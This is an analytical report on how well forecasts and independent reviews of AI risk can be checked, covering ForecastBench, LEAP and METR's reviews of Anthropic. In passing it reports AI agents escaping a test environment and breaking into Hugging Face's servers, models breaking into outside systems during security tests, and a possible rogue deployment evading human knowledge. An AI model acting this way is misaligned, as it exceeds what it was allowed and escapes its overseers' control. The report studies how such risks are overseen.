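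Direct scoring doesn't help with such small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives every disaster of a certain kind a 3% chance and another gives each a 0.38% chance. If the second is right, it would typically take about a hundred independent cases without a disaster to make the 3% estimate look implausible at the usual 5% significance level. A forecast of extinction this century covers only one case, and no forecaster would survive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

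Some forecasters with excellent records think the risk from AI is high and others think it is tiny, so a funder can influence an estimate by choosing whom to hire, without doing anything dishonest. A foundation that wants a frightening estimate can hire from the first group, an AI company that wants a reassuring one can hire from the second, and both can truthfully advertise their forecasters' records.

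The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. These questions will test forecasts made about eight years ahead, a clear improvement on three years but still far short of 2100.

### Paying for forecasts nobody can score

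The institute has also studied ways to reward honest long-range forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In one method, *reciprocal scoring*, two teams that can't communicate each try to predict the other's median forecast. If each team expects the other to work hard and reason well, its own honest estimate is usually a good guess at the other's median. The organisers can pay forecasters within days, even for a question about 2100.

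Honest answers are not the only ones that can score well, though. Suppose everyone on both teams privately believes that the chance of a disaster is 1%, but a famous scientist has just put it at 10%. If they all expect the other team to follow the scientist, each person does best by answering 10%, and both teams get perfect scores for a number nobody believes. A funder could therefore shift the forecasts by publicising a number widely enough, without influencing the forecasters directly.

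The result also depends on whose forecasts people have to predict. In the 2022 tournament, someone rewarded for matching the superforecasters should have put the risk of extinction from AI at about 0.38%, while someone rewarded for matching the experts should have put it at about 3%. The method therefore doesn't remove the bias that can come from choosing whom to hire.

Forecasters can also agree because they saw the same question wording. In research the institute published in 2023, the median answer was 5% when people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. When they gave it as "1 in" some number, after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. Reciprocal scoring could reward either answer if both teams saw the same wording.

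### The expert panel

In summer 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Repeating questions lets readers see how the same people change their minds. In spring 2026 the panel again rated how important AI would be as a technology by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. The average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

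Some LEAP questions ask panellists to predict the panel's own future opinion. One in the first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what share of panellists would then choose each description as the best match. Experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. Two readers objected, including titotal, who had also found the bug in the AI 2027 model. The institute then corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

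The other reader also complained that even the "slow" description included household robots that make coffee, and that panellists who expected less had no option to choose. One of the report's authors replied that "slow" was meant to cover anything slower as well. The rule is reasonable, but a headline about the share who expect "slow progress" would still mislead anyone who hadn't read the rule.

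The panel's question about artificial general intelligence resolves when more than half of LEAP panellists agree that such an AI exists. The median expert expects this by 2050, but the survey is planned to last three years, so someone will have to keep the panel together, or recruit a new one, for decades. Whoever pays for that will have some influence over who votes.

Questions that depend on public events can be hard to judge too. The panel's ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The institute ruled that the order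 didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling follows the question's wording, but many people who gave early dates probably had something like this order in mind.

The same survey asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The latest survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow AI progress, but 500,000 after rapid progress. At most one of these two forecasts can ever be scored, so nobody will be able to observe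 the difference between them, which a government deciding whether to speed up AI would want to know.

A few LEAP forecasts can already be compared with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, did this in October 2026. The table uses figures from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
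| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
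| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |

The errors clearly lean towards underestimates, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates this. An early check finds underestimates first, because a forecast for December can be proved too low in April but can't be proved too high until December. Part of the jump on FrontierMath also came from Epoch AI correcting faulty problems. Todd had argued in 2025 that AI might advance very quickly, which gave him a reason to look for underestimates, though he also reports that his own forecasts were too slow and that his revenue forecast may prove too high.

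### ForecastBench

The institute also tests how well AI systems forecast, using a benchmark called ForecastBench. Its questions are about future events, so models cannot have memorised the answers. The institute can therefore publish the questions, the forecasts and the scoring code without risking the contamination that Epoch AI feared with FrontierMath.

Each round has 500 questions. Software writes half from data series such as share prices. The other half come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, where a crowd has already put a probability on each event. The institute calls the second group *market questions* and the crowd's probability the *market price*. Entrants in the main contest see that price before they answer.

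In the first results, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better, and the public scored about 0.121. The best AI models scored about 0.122 when they saw the market prices and 0.136 when they didn't, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). In early 2026, the institute asked the LEAP panel when AI would beat the superforecasters on the benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

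In July 2026, less than five months after publishing those forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched the superforecasters' accuracy. The leading system, made by the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute tested whether each leading system was less accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, so none of the differences was statistically significant. That doesn't prove the systems were as accurate as the superforecasters, since a test with too little data can miss a real difference.

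The institute acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that its statistical method for comparing them with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect a new round of superforecasters' predictions in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's own superforecasters discuss questions in teams, which past experiments have found to be more accurate than working alone. The company also doubted that market questions require much human judgement, because they include questions such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record.

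Good Judgment's most serious objection was that nobody had checked whether the top systems were making their own forecasts or just adjusting the market's. An earlier analysis by the institute had found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it had been given.

### Comparing forecasters with the market price

Anyone could make part of that check because the files were public. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, did so that August in *The Copier Line*, using more than 423,000 forecasts on resolved market questions. Dominus calculated the score an entrant would get by simply submitting the price it saw. The leaderboard adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to an index, 100 × (1 − √score), on which higher is better.

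| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, from July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the institute's test models scored little better than the 50 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. When given the price, they still did worse than if they had copied it. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market price.

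No entry was significantly better than the market once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because some of 527 forecasters will beat the market by luck. It limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, so a single standout entry would need a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. Cassi's p-value was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017.

Dominus thinks it is fair to look at these two without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its standard of comparison from the start. It is much weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was already at the top of the leaderboard. The superforecasters probably added some information to the market price, though the evidence comes from only 57 questions. Cassi's system may have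 done so too, but luck probably explains more of its result, because it was the best of hundreds of entries.

Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published index had fallen from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index depends on the difficulty of all the market questions, and the newer ones were harder. A reader comparing the two figures might have concluded that people had become worse at forecasting.

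The figures Dominus takes from other sources are accurate. The p-values and caveats attributed to the institute match its July post, and the April score matches Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Dominus writes that Good Judgment replied to the institute after three weeks, but the post's own reference list dates the two articles eight days apart. This error doesn't affect the analysis. The count of 442 is Dominus's own calculation and doesn't appear in the institute's posts, but Dominus describes the method in full and links to the code, so readers can rerun it.

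### Critics with something to sell

Good Judgment has an obvious reason to play down AI forecasters, which could replace the people whose forecasts it sells. Because the data were open, the company's complaint about copying led to a calculation that anyone could repeat, and readers did not have to decide whether to trust the company or the institute. The results supported only part of the complaint. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

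A second group had reached a similar result in June, before the dispute began. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), Vaticinus Research used a statistical model to predict outcomes from the market price, then measured how much adding a forecaster's prediction improved it. Leading AI models' predictions raised the probability the statistical model gave to the actual outcome by about 0.1% on average, and superforecasters' predictions raised it by about 9%. The AI figure had not improved in two years. Some systems that could search for information did slightly better, but the evidence for this was fragile.

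The people at Vaticinus build their own forecasting systems, so they might benefit if readers had a low opinion of existing models. Dominus is anonymous, so nobody knows what stake it has. In both cases the possible conflict of interest matters fairly little, since readers could see a biased choice of method and a rival could try another.

Good Judgment also says, based on a small sample, that AI models haven't matched superforecasters in its work for clients. Outsiders can't see those questions or forecasts, so the company's financial interest is a good reason to give this claim little weight.

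The public files also have gaps, because companies that enter ForecastBench don't have to publish their systems' instructions. For one anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price, but the files don't show whether the system copied the prices or reached similar numbers through independent reasoning.

Reanalysis also cannot update the 2024 human forecasts. The best evidence on how newer human forecasts compare with AI comes from Metaculus, which regularly has professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The new difference is far from statistically significant, though four of the professionals still beat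 every individual AI system. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's reports that its professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", which is no longer true.

Neither contest tests the long-range forecasts that many funders want. For *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, spoke to people at the institute. About a year earlier, they had found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "If this happens, how likely is that?" They are now studying such questions with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with real elections or AI laws. It isn't clear how well skill at forecasting a game carries over to the real world.

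Both people and machines have found AI itself especially difficult to forecast. In the institute's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. By September, Todd reports, AI seemed to have solved one.

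## METR's reviews of AI companies' risk claims

Outsiders could check ForecastBench because its questions, forecasts and code were public. They have much less information when an AI company estimates the danger of its own models. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now calls this risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

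Testing such a claim against outcomes would take far too long. As with the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about extinction, the probabilities are so small that a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of whether the claim is right.

Open data can't guard against bias here either. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence behind its risk report could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Both reasons are credible, but a company could also use them to hide something embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell the difference. Anyone could run the AI 2027 code and claim a bounty for finding a bug, whereas Anthropic decides who sees its evidence. It has mostly chosen METR, which publishes the data behind its time horizons but can't publish a company's secrets.

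### The same answer for a different reason

On 20 October, METR published its assessment of the misalignment claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block it entirely, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented, and none of the changes affected its conclusions.

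Anthropic built its case on eight main claims. It argued, among other things, that its models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

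The reason for a risk rating matters as much as the rating, because the two kinds of reassurance don't hold up equally well as models change. Suppose the risk is the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, times the chance that it would try, times the chance that the safeguards would fail. In a hypothetical case, a company and a reviewer could assign different values to these factors and get the same risk for today's model, but differ tenfold on the risk of a later one.

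| | Model is capable | It would try | Safeguards would fail | Risk today | Risk once a model is certainly capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Reviewer | 2% | 25% | 40% | 0.2% | 10% |

A verdict that rests on limited capabilities therefore needs frequent renewal. METR published this one 97 days after the period it covers ended. METR's *Updates* shows that in those 97 days METR evaluated another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, before that model's release.

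The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's reasons for leaving them out, someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured.

Readers have to rely on METR's account of this, because they can't look at the examples and judge whether METR was too worried or not worried enough. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish the criticism when it could have stopped it.

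### What a veto can hide

A company that can block a review can choose which finished results become public, much as a drug company can by leaving a trial unpublished. Suppose METR wrote ten reviews, four of them highly critical, and companies blocked three of those four. Only one of the seven published reviews (14%) would be highly critical, compared with four of the ten written (40%). Anthropic allowed criticism in the October review, but readers wouldn't know about a blocked review unless someone disclosed it.

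Earlier in 2026, METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

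The companies could decide which of their non-public facts appeared in the report, but they had no right to approve the report or change its overall conclusion. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

The companies could still hide quite a lot, because METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective call. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers would learn little about which was the most careless.

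The biggest gap was that a company could withdraw without the public knowing. METR first wrote each company a private report, and the company could read it and then withdraw at any time before approving the release of its information. Nothing suggests that any company did this, but if a fifth company had joined and left, the published report could have looked the same. METR could close this gap by announcing the participants at the start, much as registers list drug trials before they begin.

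| METR's work | What METR could examine | What the company could do | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Withhold its own information or leave silently | Some redactions, not all of them noted |
| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or block the review | No redactions |
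| Assessment of AI research speed, 5 November 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |

Anthropic did not interfere with the review over which it had the most power. It had less formal power over the November assessment but used it far more, probably because METR had seen much more confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up its competitors.

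The November terms at least let readers see roughly what evidence was missing. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. This evidence underlies the AI Futures Project's largest forecast revision of the year.

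A reviewer can also judge whether redactions are reasonable. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) compared the full and redacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance. This finding helps readers who trust METR, but for other readers it is another judgement they can't check.

### What private access caught

Private access is especially good at catching mismatches between what a company believes and what it tells the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from the August report. In the public edition, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the internal edition, it put its central estimate just below two and added that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible.

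METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2". The public wording was technically accurate, but most readers would not take it to mean 1.97, and they could not have learned from the public report how close the number was.

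In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Companies have an interest in not announcing too soon that their models have crossed such a threshold.

METR had been more critical of the February edition. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR (2026) also published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it promised another if the final changes affected its opinion. Because both versions are online, readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic responded.

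Preparing for an outside review can lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering transcripts for METR in August, the company found a set that its search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

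### Who pays the reviewer

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its money comes from donations by wealthy individuals and foundations such as the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. With that much money, METR doesn't need fees from AI companies, which removes the most obvious source of funder bias.

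METR does accept free use of the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It calls this free use "significant" but doesn't give its value. METR could presumably pay for some of it now, but it can't buy access to a model that a company hasn't released.

METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including any made at their direction, so an employee can't avoid the rule by asking a charitable fund to send the money. The rule, as worded on METR's website, doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares in a company that METR reviews.

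METR tells its donors that humanity could lose control of AI, and people who give money for that reason may believe alarming findings more readily than reassuring ones. METR's agreement that the risk from Anthropic's models was low is a little more convincing because such donors would probably have preferred a different answer.

Donors also like to hear that their money has paid for something important. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for supporters, calls the Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date and emphasises its "unprecedented access". METR's public summary is more modest and says the project "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The *Progress Report* is only a short summary and doesn't mention the silent exit or the unmarked redactions, but it shows that access helps METR raise money as well as do research.

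Readers can't assume they know about all of METR's relationships. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy with six levels, which covers METR's funding and its dealings with AI companies as well as the companies' secrets. Some secrecy is unavoidable in this work, but for its company assessments, METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest it hasn't managed to remove.

### Depending on an invitation

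METR needs the companies' cooperation more than their money. It acknowledges that the need for good relationships affected the Frontier Risk Report. That need was one reason for the silent exit, and METR also contested redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but a reviewer who fears losing access may demand stronger evidence for criticism than for praise. The report could then be too favorable to the companies even if every sentence in it were true. METR stands by its conclusions, but outsiders would need to see the omitted claims to judge whether it was too cautious.

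Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that if METR's staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors, METR as a whole would probably have to step aside.

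Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak on the point Gyges raises, because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. Anthropic later expanded METR's access, in October. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. These changes answer part of the criticism, but six people are still few for a company of Anthropic's size, and their access still depends on Anthropic's invitation.

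METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because it publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May and had more access by the autumn than before. A harder test would be a review that found a risk high enough to delay a valuable product. None of METR's three autumn verdicts on Anthropic reported a risk that high.

With more reviewers, outside review of Anthropic's claims would depend less on METR's judgement. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others. If two groups saw the same evidence and published separately, readers could at least compare their conclusions. But a company with several reviewers can give the most access to the least critical one.

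In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that private judgement is a good foundation. Cotra argues that companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can audit private books because accounting rules are public, but METR is still working out the rules for judging the evidence, so outside experts would need to see much more of that evidence to improve the rules.

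### The dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer also depends on employees speaking frankly. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

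ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no further explanation. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

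The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled, and confidentiality could be a good reason for not saying or just an excuse. A company can reasonably discipline someone who shares secrets carelessly, even with an evaluator it has invited in. But if it can punish staff for how they talk to that evaluator without explaining what they did wrong, their colleagues will probably tell the evaluator less.

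The researchers feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. Although METR can report redactions, this kind of pressure would be very hard to see in a published review because METR can't report what employees decide not to mention.

After the dispute, on 22 October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The testing may have taken place before the dismissals, so the announcement doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff still speak as freely to METR as they did in August.
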